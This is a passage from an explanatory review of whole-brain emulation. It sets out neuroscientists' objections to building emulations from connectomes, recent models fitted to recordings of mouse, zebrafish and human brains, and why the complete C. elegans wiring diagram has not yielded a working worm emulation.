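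The project's supporters compared it with the Human Genome Project, which biologists had also criticised at first. Frégnac and Laurent rejected the comparison because the genome project had well-defined goals and its difficulties were mostly technological. Its researchers knew they wanted the order of the bases in human DNA, and they could tell when they had it. Researchers who set out to "collect the data on the brain" have no similarly specific goal, so they can't tell when they have finished.

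Frégnac (2017) made a broader complaint in *Big Data and the Industrialization of Neuroscience*. He wrote that neuroscientists once had little data and felt close to understanding the mind, but were now flooded with data and losing any overall picture, because each new instrument exposed more variables and mechanisms. A passage in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* similarly contrasts exponentially growing data with understanding that lags well behind.

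On this argument, researchers lack a whole-system theory, or at least hypotheses about what circuits do. A defender of the instruments view can answer that Frégnac and Laurent were judging a project that promised understanding, whereas an emulation only has to work. Its builders would be testing the hypothesis that the model will behave like the brain. That gives them an aim, but they still have to choose what to measure. A brain contains many kinds of molecule that might matter, and no scan records them all. Myers notes that the chemicals that preserve a cell's structure for the electron microscope also destroy some information about its proteins and ions. If the builders later discover that they needed something they didn't measure, they can't go back to the same brain and measure it.

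In his October 2015 New York Times essay *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?*, Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, saw no reason in principle why a future civilisation couldn't rebuild a mind from detailed knowledge of its brain's structure. But he thought the necessary detail was probably far beyond what existing methods could preserve.

Miller began with the connectome. The best reconstruction at the time covered a tiny piece of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and his "wild guess" was that mapping a whole human brain would take centuries. That part of his case looks weaker now. Nine years later, researchers had mapped the whole brain of an adult fly, and the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain has fallen to an amount that a large science programme could raise.

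Miller's other point has held up better. A connectome might give an average strength for each synapse, but each signal can raise or lower that strength for milliseconds to tens of seconds. Learning also alters both the strength and the pattern of these short-term changes over minutes to years. Miller compared a model with one fixed number per synapse to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between airports.

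A synapse may also have to regulate how easily it changes. If every synapse changed easily, new memories would soon overwrite old ones, and if none did, the brain could hardly learn. According to the theories Miller favours, how much the next experience will alter a synapse depends on that synapse's history and is continually adjusted. The machinery for this contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein. For each synapse, a modeller would therefore need at least its present strength and readiness to change, and a rule for updating both.

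These are parameters and component models, so Miller's argument requires much less theory than Frégnac's, and no explanation of how the cortex thinks. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply from a group that promotes research into preserving brains after death, accepts most of Miller's facts but disputes his conclusions. It points out that existing neuron models already represented hundreds of properties, and that modellers could add the rest if necessary. The brain is also noisy and has a good deal of redundancy, so it is unlikely to rely on the exact state of individual molecules.

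The foundation describes a way to find out how much detail a model needs. Researchers run the same experiment on living tissue and on the model, then compare the responses. If the two match as closely as an electrophysiologist would require, the model has enough detail for that purpose. The test needs no theory of the mind. It works less well when a model fails, because researchers can't tell from a mismatch which of many possible omissions caused it.

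The same reply also concedes something to the sceptics. It suggests that an emulation could leave out some features of the brain, such as perineuronal nets (meshes of molecules around certain neurons), if they only help to stabilise memories and don't store them. But leaving them out safely requires knowing where memories are stored, and the foundation says neuroscience is only beginning to ask such questions. An explanation of memory storage would be much less than a theory of the mind, but more than a list of component rules.

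Miller's essay drew a response from the psychologist Gary Marcus, which Myers quotes. Marcus accepted the complexity but said Miller had ignored the pace of technology, and he expected uploads within a century or two. Myers objected that Marcus was treating the whole problem as counting parts. He went much further than Miller, arguing that a copy would have to capture the position and state of every molecule in the brain at one instant. Sandberg and Bostrom require nothing like this, even for an individual emulation. Myers's standard seems too strict, because a living brain constantly replaces its molecules while its owner remains recognisably the same person.

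### How chemistry changes what a circuit does

Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies the nerve cells that control a crab's stomach, argued in 2013 that a connectome is necessary but not enough to understand how a nervous system works, because each wiring diagram is compatible with many different working circuits. Bargmann had made part of this argument in *Beyond the connectome* (2012).

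Neurons often influence each other by several routes at once. One cell may inhibit another directly through a chemical synapse while also affecting it through a chain of electrical synapses, which let current pass straight from cell to cell. The wiring diagram shows both routes, but not which one dominates. Neurons with similar connections can also have different ion channels, so one may fire steadily while another fires in bursts.

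Neuromodulators add to the uncertainty because they can strengthen one route and silence another. Many diffuse far from where neurons release them, and some arrive in the blood as hormones, so an electron microscope can't show which cells they act on. Bargmann and Marder relied mainly on worms and crabs, but they found the same features in the vertebrate retina. Around dawn, certain retinal cells release dopamine, which switches the retina from night vision to day vision. Among other effects, it closes electrical synapses on the pathway from the rods, the receptors used in dim light. The cells and their connections stay in place, so scans at midnight and noon could produce the same wiring diagram.

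The same point can be put in terms of the earlier equation. If *mᵢ* stands for the concentrations of neuromodulators around part *i*, its rule becomes

*xᵢ(t+1) = fₖ(xᵢ(t), uᵢ(t), θᵢ, mᵢ(t))*,

and the model needs further rules for how cells release each modulator, how it spreads and how it breaks down. The connectome supplies part of *uᵢ*, the signals from other cells, and says little about *mᵢ*.

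A defender of the instruments view can accept all of this. The new terms are still local, and Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 already includes the effects of modulation. Molecular labels and experiments on living cells could supply the missing rules, but the number of experiments could be very large. The worm alone has more than 100 neuropeptides, which are one class of neuromodulator. Researchers could test them one at a time if their effects added up, but if they interact, 100 of them make 4,950 pairs to test on each type of cell, even without varying the doses or testing three together. A general principle that predicted the combined effects would save much of this work, and finding one would count as a discovery about the brain.

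Bargmann and Marder asked mostly for better experimental tools, with which to detect electrical synapses, follow neuromodulators in living animals and silence a single connection without disturbing the rest of the cell. The results would go into component models. Proponents of emulation have since adopted much of this programme, including recording from living animals. There is also some evidence that wiring constrains activity more than the sceptics' examples suggest. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes two preprints in which the worm's connectome looked quite unlike maps of its neurons' activity but could still help predict that activity.

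Bargmann and Marder did think something besides data was missing. They said the largest challenge with big circuits would be finding ways for people to understand the results, since humans are bad at thinking about many nonlinear processes at once. They warned that scientists would otherwise build a machine that understood the human brain better than they did. A neuroscientist who wants an explanation would consider that a failure, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom would regard a working model as a success even if nobody fully understood it.

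### The claim that no computer could do it

Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for connecting brains to machines, and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015) that no Turing machine could simulate a brain. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a fixed program one step at a time, with as much memory as it needs. Any ordinary digital computer can do only what some Turing machine can do. If Nicolelis and Cicurel are right, the computability assumption in Sandberg and Bostrom's list is false, and no better instruments, component models or whole-system theory would make it possible to emulate a brain on a digital computer. They deny that emulation is feasible, whereas Miller, Bargmann and Marder describe knowledge that scientists could in principle acquire.

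Nicolelis and Cicurel point out that brains are partly analog. Spikes are all-or-nothing events, but the currents in bundles of nerve fibres also create electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and can affect the neurons in turn. They think that perception and thought emerge from the constant interaction between neurons and fields across the whole brain, and that no program can capture it. They also cite mathematical results about the limits of computation, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

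The usual reply to the first point is that a computer can approximate a continuous quantity as finely as it needs to. Storing a number with *M* binary digits divides a range *R* into steps of size *R*/2ᴹ. A neuron's voltage varies over roughly 100 millivolts, so 16 digits give steps of about 1.5 microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical activity at tens of microvolts. Differences much smaller than the noise can't reliably carry information, because the noise would drown them out. Small errors may still grow, but the looser standard for emulation already allows for that. The same reply applies to electromagnetic fields, which engineers routinely calculate on digital computers.

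Turing's theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It rules out a single program that answers the question for every case, and nobody has shown that a human brain can do this. To establish their conclusion, Nicolelis and Cicurel would need to identify a process in the brain that affects behaviour and that no computer can approximate closely enough, and they haven't done so. Defenders of emulation can't prove that no such process exists. The Church–Turing thesis, which they sometimes cite, says only that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following explicit rules. Emulation also assumes that the physics of the brain is computable. Known physics gives good reason to believe this, at least to the precision needed to emulate an organ as noisy as the brain.

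A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The electric fields around neurons do influence when nearby neurons fire (ephaptic coupling), and the Brain Preservation Foundation lists this effect among the features of the brain that neuroscientists still describe poorly. If it matters to behaviour, a model in which cells communicate only through synapses and neuromodulators will be inaccurate. Modellers would then have to calculate the fields and measure how each type of neuron responds to them, which would require more work on component models and more computing power.

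## The view that recording and perturbing live brains can stand in for theory

Much of what Miller, Bargmann and Marder found missing from a wiring diagram, such as the effects of neuromodulators, happens only in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers should measure it there. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, they don't think emulation has to wait for an explanation of the mind, but they agree with the sceptics that scans of dead tissue leave too much out. They think the field mainly lacks data, and that it needs recordings of neurons in living animals, labels that show which molecules sit at each synapse, and perturbation experiments, in which an experimenter activates or silences chosen neurons and records what changes.

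Existing models have been described as "severely data-constrained". Very few datasets include both a recording of brain activity and a connectome from the same animal, and most models leave out neuromodulators altogether.

Frégnac and Laurent argued that researchers can't choose what to measure without hypotheses about what circuits do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it "a strictly empirical question" which details an emulation needs. They want modellers to build the best model they can, find where it departs from the animal, measure whatever might account for the difference, and try again. As noted earlier, though, modellers can't tell from a mismatch which of many omissions caused it. The group's solution is to start with animals so small that researchers can measure nearly everything. With such a dataset, modellers could leave details out one at a time and see which ones matter.

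That is the first part of their "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. The second part is technology for mammals: cheaper connectomes, computers with more memory, and methods for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Researchers would learn the rules for that inference from the small animals and apply them to scans of mouse or human brains. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly will take three to eight years, and that a human emulation will take a few decades.

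The plan for mammals depends on rules found in small animals also holding in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for the worm, whose neurons mostly signal with graded voltages instead of spikes and rely heavily on chemicals released outside synapses. Zebrafish neurons do spike, so they are a better guide. Researchers could also check the rules in small pieces of mouse cortex that have been both recorded and mapped. If the rules failed there, researchers would have to work out why, which might take theory.

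### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until its activity matches a recording. Suppose a microscope records *N* neurons at *T* moments, and let *yᵢ(t)* be the activity of neuron *i* at time *t*. The modeller first chooses the model's form, which might be a set of component models joined according to a connectome, or a general-purpose artificial neural network whose wiring doesn't resemble the animal's. The parameters, *θ*, start as rough guesses.

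The model then predicts each neuron's activity from the stimulus and from what the neurons were doing shortly before. If *ŷᵢ(t)* is the prediction, one common measure of error is the average gap between prediction and recording:

*L(θ) = (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ |ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)|*.

Software calculates how *L* would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces *L*, and repeats this many times.

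A low error at this stage is weak evidence for the model, because a model with enough parameters can fit even the noise in a recording. Modellers therefore set part of the recording aside before fitting. Afterwards, they freeze *θ* and calculate the error on the part they set aside. They also compare the result with a crude rule, such as predicting that every neuron's activity will stay the same.

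How much a model's good score means depends on which data the modellers held out for testing. A few minutes from the middle of the same recording session make an easy test, because the animal was doing much the same thing before and after. Responses to a new kind of stimulus are harder to predict, and responses to perturbations are harder still, because silencing a group of neurons can put the brain into a state that never occurs naturally.

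### What researchers can record

Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers genetically modify an animal so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does during a spike. In many types of neuron, the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. In voltage imaging, the protein responds to the cell's voltage and can reveal single spikes, but the signal is weaker. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond, but only in cells close to the probe. The recordings below are among the largest that Zanichelli and colleagues list. The mouse percentages are approximate and assume a mouse brain has 70 million neurons.

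| Animal and method | Neurons recorded | Readings per second | Share of the animal's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | About 150 | 1.7 | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | More than 70,000 | About 1 | 70–80% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | More than 200 | 25–33% |
| Mouse cortex, calcium | Up to 1 million | 2 | About 1% |
| Mouse cortex, voltage | More than 300 | 400 | Less than 0.001% |
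| Mouse, electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Enough to time spikes to the millisecond | Less than 0.01% |

In 2008 the largest calcium recordings covered a few thousand neurons, and electrodes could follow a few hundred. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings now capture about a hundred times as much per second, counting both the number of neurons and the speed. Yet no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. The fly brain is difficult to image because the air-filled tubes that supply its oxygen scatter light. One team surgically removed these tubes and imaged a whole fly brain 28 times a second, but its microscope could only separate points about 10 micrometres apart in depth, which is more than the width of most cell bodies in the central brain (2 to 6 micrometres).

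The gap is much larger in mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of readings per second from each, capped at 200. A complete recording of a larval zebrafish's 100,000 neurons would come to 20 million readings per second. The voltage recording in the table already reaches a quarter to a third of that, although it comes from a single fish. A complete recording of a mouse brain would come to 14 billion, which is 7,000 times the 2 million reached by the million-neuron recording. Technicians can spend years imaging a preserved brain, but a recording has to capture a living brain's activity as it happens, through tissue that blocks light. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains long before comparable recordings.

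Most recordings also last only minutes or hours, and experimenters usually hold the animal's head still. Chemistry is harder to follow than electrical activity. Researchers have sensors for dopamine, serotonin and several other neuromodulators in mice, but for only a few neuropeptides. Studies have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. In the equation from the previous section, *mᵢ(t)* stands for the neuromodulators around each part of the brain, and most of these are still unmeasured.

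### A predictive model of mouse visual cortex

The best-known fitted model of a mammal's brain comes from MICrONS, a consortium that records from mouse visual cortex and then maps the same tissue. Eric Wang and his colleagues published it in Nature in April 2025. It is a foundation model, meaning a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to new tasks. According to The Transmitter, it was trained on calcium recordings of about 135,000 neurons across mouse visual cortex. It can predict responses to new stimuli and generalise to new mice.

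The mice watched films made for people. Mice see movement better than detail, and SciTechDaily reports that the researchers considered action films close enough to what a mouse might see in nature.

For one mouse, the consortium could also compare the model with anatomy. It had recorded about 75,000 neurons during fourteen 80-minute sessions over six days, then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same animal's visual cortex with electron microscopes. The fitted model contained a description of how each neuron responded to what the mouse saw. The Debrief reports that researchers used these descriptions to predict the neurons' cell types, branch shapes and patterns in their connections, although nobody had trained the model on anatomy. They checked the predictions of location, cell type and connections against the electron microscope images, according to Stanford Medicine (2025).

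This is good evidence that a cortical neuron's function and structure are closely related. But an emulation of a scanned brain needs the opposite inference, from structure to activity, and a model that is good at one may be no help with the other. The model also covers only about 0.2% as many neurons as a mouse brain contains, and nearly all of them are involved in vision. *The Enigma Project* at Stanford, a later effort led by Andreas Tolias, trains networks of about a billion parameters on neural activity together with the animal's behaviour and what it sees.

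### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, is a public test of how well models can forecast activity across nearly a whole vertebrate brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the data come from one larval zebrafish, whose head the researchers held still while they recorded more than 70,000 neurons about once a second for two hours. The fish saw nine kinds of visual display, including moving gratings, drifting dots and flashes of light and dark. Electrodes on its motor nerves picked up its attempts to swim, and the display moved accordingly.

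Modellers train on about 70% of the recording, drawn from eight of the nine conditions. They test their models on unseen stretches of those eight and on all of the ninth. The score is the average error *L* defined above.

Most entries forecast one activity trace per neuron. Immer and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on the raw three-dimensional video, so that it could use information lost in reducing each cell to a single number. Their network did better than the trace-based models when given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In the ninth condition, it generalised better to the next second than to later ones. Training it first on data from two other fish did not improve it.

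The shortage of data may explain much of this. The training set contains only about 5,000 moments, but if each neuron's next value could depend on every other neuron, even the simplest model would have some 70,000 weights to estimate per neuron. Modellers can avoid this by assuming which neurons matter to which, but the recording alone doesn't supply those assumptions. A connectome would, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected one for this same fish within about a year.

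### Why predicting activity is not yet emulation

A model can predict a brain's activity accurately and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose neuron C excites neuron A and, a moment later, neuron B, while A and B have no connection. In every ordinary recording, A's activity will precede B's, so a model that predicts B from A will score well, and more recordings of the same kind will only increase confidence in it. If an experimenter silences A, the model will predict that B falls silent too, but B will keep firing. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model has matched the outputs *O* without finding the rule *f*.

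Forecasting is also easier than emulation, because a forecasting model starts each prediction from the animal's real activity, whereas an emulation would have to run on its own output, so its errors could build up. The video model of the zebrafish has no body and doesn't represent how the display affects the fish's neurons or how those neurons move its tail. Calcium imaging is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons in a larval zebrafish.

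Neuroscientists disagree about what such models are good for. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect models of the brain to keep improving with more data, as language models did. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in The Journal of Neuroscience whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body. An emulation could work without such an explanation, but it would still have to get the causes of brain activity right. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) makes a similar distinction, reporting that most models of whole human brains can reproduce a person's activity patterns but work largely as "descriptive simulators" and can't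 be relied on to predict the effect of an intervention.

### Measuring a living person's brain

The shortage of data is most severe for humans. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues reviewed the problem in *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* (2026), in Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering. They use "digital twin brain" to mean a model of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating as the person changes. So it can't come from a scan that destroys the brain.

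Zhang and her colleagues propose a "measurement-defined emulation scale". University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains that the scale grades a digital twin by the measurements behind it, not by how many neurons it contains. The grade depends on how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether researchers can repeat them. Feng's human-scale simulation would rank high by size but low by measurement, because it relied on MRI. Feng, who is also at Warwick, says current models reproduce only selected features of a brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the review classes them as partial counterparts, which do not track the brain they represent.

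The review recommends combining several imperfect methods. Electron microscopy would give exact wiring for small samples of tissue, statistical maps would give typical cell types and circuits for larger areas, and MRI would fit these to one person's brain. This could produce a useful medical model, but it is much less promising for emulating an individual, because the statistical maps would fill in most synapses with typical values instead of the person's own.

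The Brighter Side of News describes a 2025 simulator that adjusted its internal state to electrical recordings from macaques as they arrived, and distinguished waking from anaesthesia. That distinction is coarse, but a model built from a single scan can't keep adjusting to new data.

Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which began in November 2026, will test how much can be learned by scanning from outside the skull. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train a foundation model on it. Participants will lie in a powerful MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to within about a millimetre but is slow. They will also wear a helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond. Chan (2026),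 in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, notes that the helmet has trouble locating the source of a signal, so the team needs both. The team also hopes to predict the effects of perturbations, such as where to stimulate a diseased brain to make it healthier. When Chan wrote, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

The Transmitter reported doubts about the project's scientific usefulness and its feasibility. The main difficulty for emulation is resolution. The largest detailed map of human cortex covers about one cubic millimetre and contains some 16,000 neurons, so a scanner that resolves a millimetre averages over thousands of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues give such methods little space because they can't supply the detail emulation needs.

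According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project's leaders propose to get round this by forcing a model to match both kinds of scan as well as detailed behaviour. They hypothesise that the model will reach a higher resolution than either scan, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could provide. This might work for groups of neurons that behave in regular ways. But many different patterns of activity among 16,000 cells would produce the same blood flow and the same magnetic field, and the model's assumptions would determine which pattern it produced. The team plans to test its model on conditions it hasn't seen, on other laboratories' data and against simpler models. A comparison with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons would test the hypothesis more directly. The project's stated aims are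 research and medicine, though, which it could achieve without coming anywhere near an emulation.

### Whether a fitted model holds outside its data

Critics of fitting can point out that a brain spends its life in situations nobody recorded. Tolias himself calls generalising beyond the training data "the holy grail" in an interview on SciTechDaily. The mouse model's success with new stimuli is encouraging, but those stimuli were still visual. Memory is a harder case, and it raises the same problem as the language model trained on a diary. If an animal never recalls something while researchers are recording, the recording may contain no trace of it, however long the session.

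Defenders of the data view reply that they would train models on perturbed activity as well as ordinary activity. Perturbations can expose false causes, as in the example of the three neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a network this way on courting fruit flies. Cowley's team filmed 459 pairs, and in each experimental condition they silenced one of 23 types of neuron that carry visual information from the male's eyes to his central brain. Their network had a narrow middle layer of 23 units, one for each type. When it trained on flies with a silenced type, they set the matching unit to zero. The network could predict the behaviour of all the flies only if each unit did roughly the same job as the neurons it stood for.

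Cowley and colleagues then recorded from five of the types in real flies and found a 35% correlation with the network's units. The correlation is modest, but they had trained the network only on behaviour, with no neural data. The technique constrained only the middle layer, so the rest of the network could still work quite differently from a fly's brain.

Wiring that individuals share also constrains models. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of a larval zebrafish's brainstem that holds its eyes in position. If every neuron could connect to every other, a model would have nine million connection strengths to fit. The map ruled out more than 99% of them, and the modellers based the strengths of the rest on the number of synapses. With wiring from this one fish, their model correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons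 in 20 other fish would respond to changes in eye position.

That result shows that knowing the wiring can reduce how much of a model has to be fitted, at least in a small circuit. Besides the wiring map, the modellers drew on earlier physiological studies to decide which transmitters the neurons used. Wiring shared across animals also can't capture what makes one animal different from another, so an emulation of an individual would have to get those differences from that animal's own scan.

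Perturbing neurons one at a time soon becomes impractical in larger brains. Experimenters still can't reliably target single neurons in a zebrafish. Even if they could perturb one every minute without a break, 100,000 neurons would take 69 days, and the larval stage lasts less than 30. At the same rate, a worm's roughly 300 neurons would take five hours. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed a systematic programme to perturb them all.

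## The worm: why a complete wiring diagram has not yielded an emulation

Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* since 1986, and computers have been able to run a model of that size for decades. Yet nobody has built an emulation of the worm that neuroscientists accept. Sceptics cite this as evidence that a wiring diagram is a poor guide to how a nervous system works. Advocates of emulation reply that hardly anyone tried, or that experimenters could not collect the data a model needs.

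### Early attempts

The 1986 map combined images of five worms and lacked the strengths of the connections and other values, which modellers had to fill in. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 history by the worm researcher Michael Skuhersky, describes how a group at Hiroshima University used machine learning in 2004 to find values that made a virtual worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one would. The virtual worm could do little else, and there was no evidence that its values resembled those in a living worm.

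The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. He and Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, gathered a loose group of academics to build an open-source model of the whole animal. They had good information about the worm's muscles and the physics of its swimming, but very little about its living neurons. According to Carboncopies, they worked from published plots of electrical recordings, using search algorithms to adjust models of ion channels. In 2015 Larson said the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. Ten years later, Skuhersky wrote that it had since made no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, because the data weren't available.

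David Dalrymple started a rival project, Nemaload, at MIT. He thought the connectome was of little use by itself and compared it to a circuit diagram with the component symbols removed. He planned to use optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons so that light can activate or silence them. An automated system would perturb a living worm's neurons thousands of times, record the effects and choose the next perturbation. According to *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014, and 99.8% by the start of 2020.

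He left the project in 2012. By his own account, he had raised about $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and $100,000 from investor Peter Thiel, but needed about $1 million. He believes almost nobody worked towards uploading a worm between 2014 and 2017, and blames academic incentives. The project needed advances in genetics, optics, computer vision and modelling all at once. It had no obvious medical use, and a half-finished version would have produced few results worth publishing.

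### Activating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues carried out an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had wanted. They bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein system for activating the cell, a calcium indicator for recording its activity, and coloured markers for identifying it. They immobilised 113 of these worms while keeping them awake. In each worm, they aimed a laser at a spot the size of a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes.

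That schedule allows about 9,000 activations in total. Each one tests every neuron visible under the microscope, so the team measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Signals from neuron A to neuron B and from B to A count as separate pairs. Most of the worm's neurons are in the head, and the recordings included 186 of the 188 there.

In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the team to call the pair "functionally connected". The standard was strict, and many other pairs showed responses too inconsistent to count either way. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. That figure is probably too low, because a calcium recording shows inhibition only when the second neuron is already active.

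Neurons with a direct connection in the wiring diagram were more likely to be functionally connected, and the chance fell as the shortest path between two neurons grew longer. But in a large fraction of directly wired pairs, the second neuron reliably failed to respond.

Synapse counts alone don't give a fair test of the wiring, because a signal can also travel through other neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that took every path into account. They set the strengths of its connections from the connectome and used gene expression, meaning which genes are active in each cell, to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. For the timing of signals they used common assumptions. They then activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using the score

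*R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²*,

where *r* is the measured response of a pair, *r̂* is the predicted response after scaling, and *r̄* is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so its predictions were worse than a constant guess. It did have some success in picking out the stronger connections: pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

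The missing strengths might have explained the failure, so the team fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The score improved but was still poor. The fit relied on simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't rule out that some set of strengths would work. But it suggests that the wiring diagram was missing more than the strengths and signs of its connections.

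### Signals that bypass the wiring

The wiring diagram omits communication by chemicals that drift between unconnected cells. Neurons release these chemicals, which include neuropeptides, from packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses somewhat better, though still poorly.

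The neuron RID shows the effect clearly. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants their responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on synapses with a single point of contact, which appear in only one of the four individual connectomes the team consulted.

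The team then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants. They found 53 candidates for communication without synapses. This is probably an undercount, since the search would miss any pair that also communicates through the wiring. Signals between the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as those between other pairs, and some signals that depended on dense-core vesicles took less than a second. Researchers already knew that neuropeptides could adjust how excitable neurons are over longer periods, but in these worms they also seemed to carry fast signals between neurons, as synapses do.

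An emulation therefore can't always treat the neuromodulator term *mᵢ(t)* in the earlier equation as a slowly changing background. Sometimes the term carries the signal itself, and leaving it out would remove whole connections from the model.

Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) used gene expression to approach the same problem. They worked out which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have a matching receptor, and so where peptide signals could pass. Randi and colleagues report that this map predicted that a type of neuron called AVD would be among the 25 best-connected in the peptide network, and that AVD cells would respond to their own peptides. The worm has two AVD neurons, one on each side of the body, with little or no wiring between them. When Randi's team activated the right one, the left one responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, as expected if each cell can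 detect the peptides the other releases.

A peptide map based on gene expression shows which signals are possible, but not how strong they are or when they occur. The activation experiment shows that a signal arrived but doesn't identify its route. A model that represents the chemistry directly would need both kinds of data, plus measurements of how far each peptide spreads and how long it lasts.

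Randi and colleagues also showed that a model can do without the chemistry for some purposes. For each response they calculated a *kernel*, a curve *k* that converts the first neuron's recent activity *x* into the second neuron's activity *y*:

*y(t) = Στ k(τ) x(t − τ)*,

where *τ* is the delay. A simulation built from these kernels was better than the wiring-based one at predicting which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms. It worked best when the team drove it with a selected set of six neurons. The kernels include the effects of peptides automatically, since they describe what happened and not how.

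The recordings come from modified worms, though, which crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The team also held them still while recording. The same pair of neurons could give responses that differed between trials in size, timing and even sign, probably because the worm's internal state changed and individuals differed. Most of what a neuron does is combine several inputs, and activating neurons one at a time can't show how it does this.

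A comparison of the worm's wiring and signal maps again found a surprising number of differences, according to a September 2025 New Scientist report quoted in Mind Matters' *Even a worm's brain proves hard to explain*.

### What current models can do

The connectome is still useful to modellers who also have recordings. Andrew Leifer, who worked on the atlas, later built a model with Matthew Creamer and Jonathan Pillow in which one neuron can directly influence another only where the connectome shows a connection. They fitted the strengths of these connections to recordings of living worms, and the model could predict activity across the brain. This is one of the results behind the earlier observation that the worm's wiring does not resemble its activity but helps to predict it.

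*Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* (2024) describes a similar model, which predicts each neuron's activity from the past activity of the neurons that synapse onto it. The researchers used it for "virtual optogenetics". They started the model from a real worm's state at five different moments, switched on the neuron AVE, and compared the later activity of another neuron, AVA, with its activity when they held AVE at zero. Randi and colleagues had found that activating AVE in a living worm excites AVA, so experimenters can check predictions of this kind.

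None of these models has a body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that other worm models now do, and that they reproduce basic behaviours in a closed loop, where the body's movements change what the simulated neurons sense. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published the most prominent of these, BAAIWorm, in 2024. It combines a model of the nervous system with a body and an environment. But *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025) objects that it includes only 136 of the 302 neurons, that the worm can only zigzag forward, and that it can't learn. Its 45% of the neurons is well below the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain".

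Two more models from 2025 each cover part of what an emulation would have to do. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models the neurons one step before those that drive the muscles. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines wiring, neural activity and body mechanics to trace pathways from sensation to movement.

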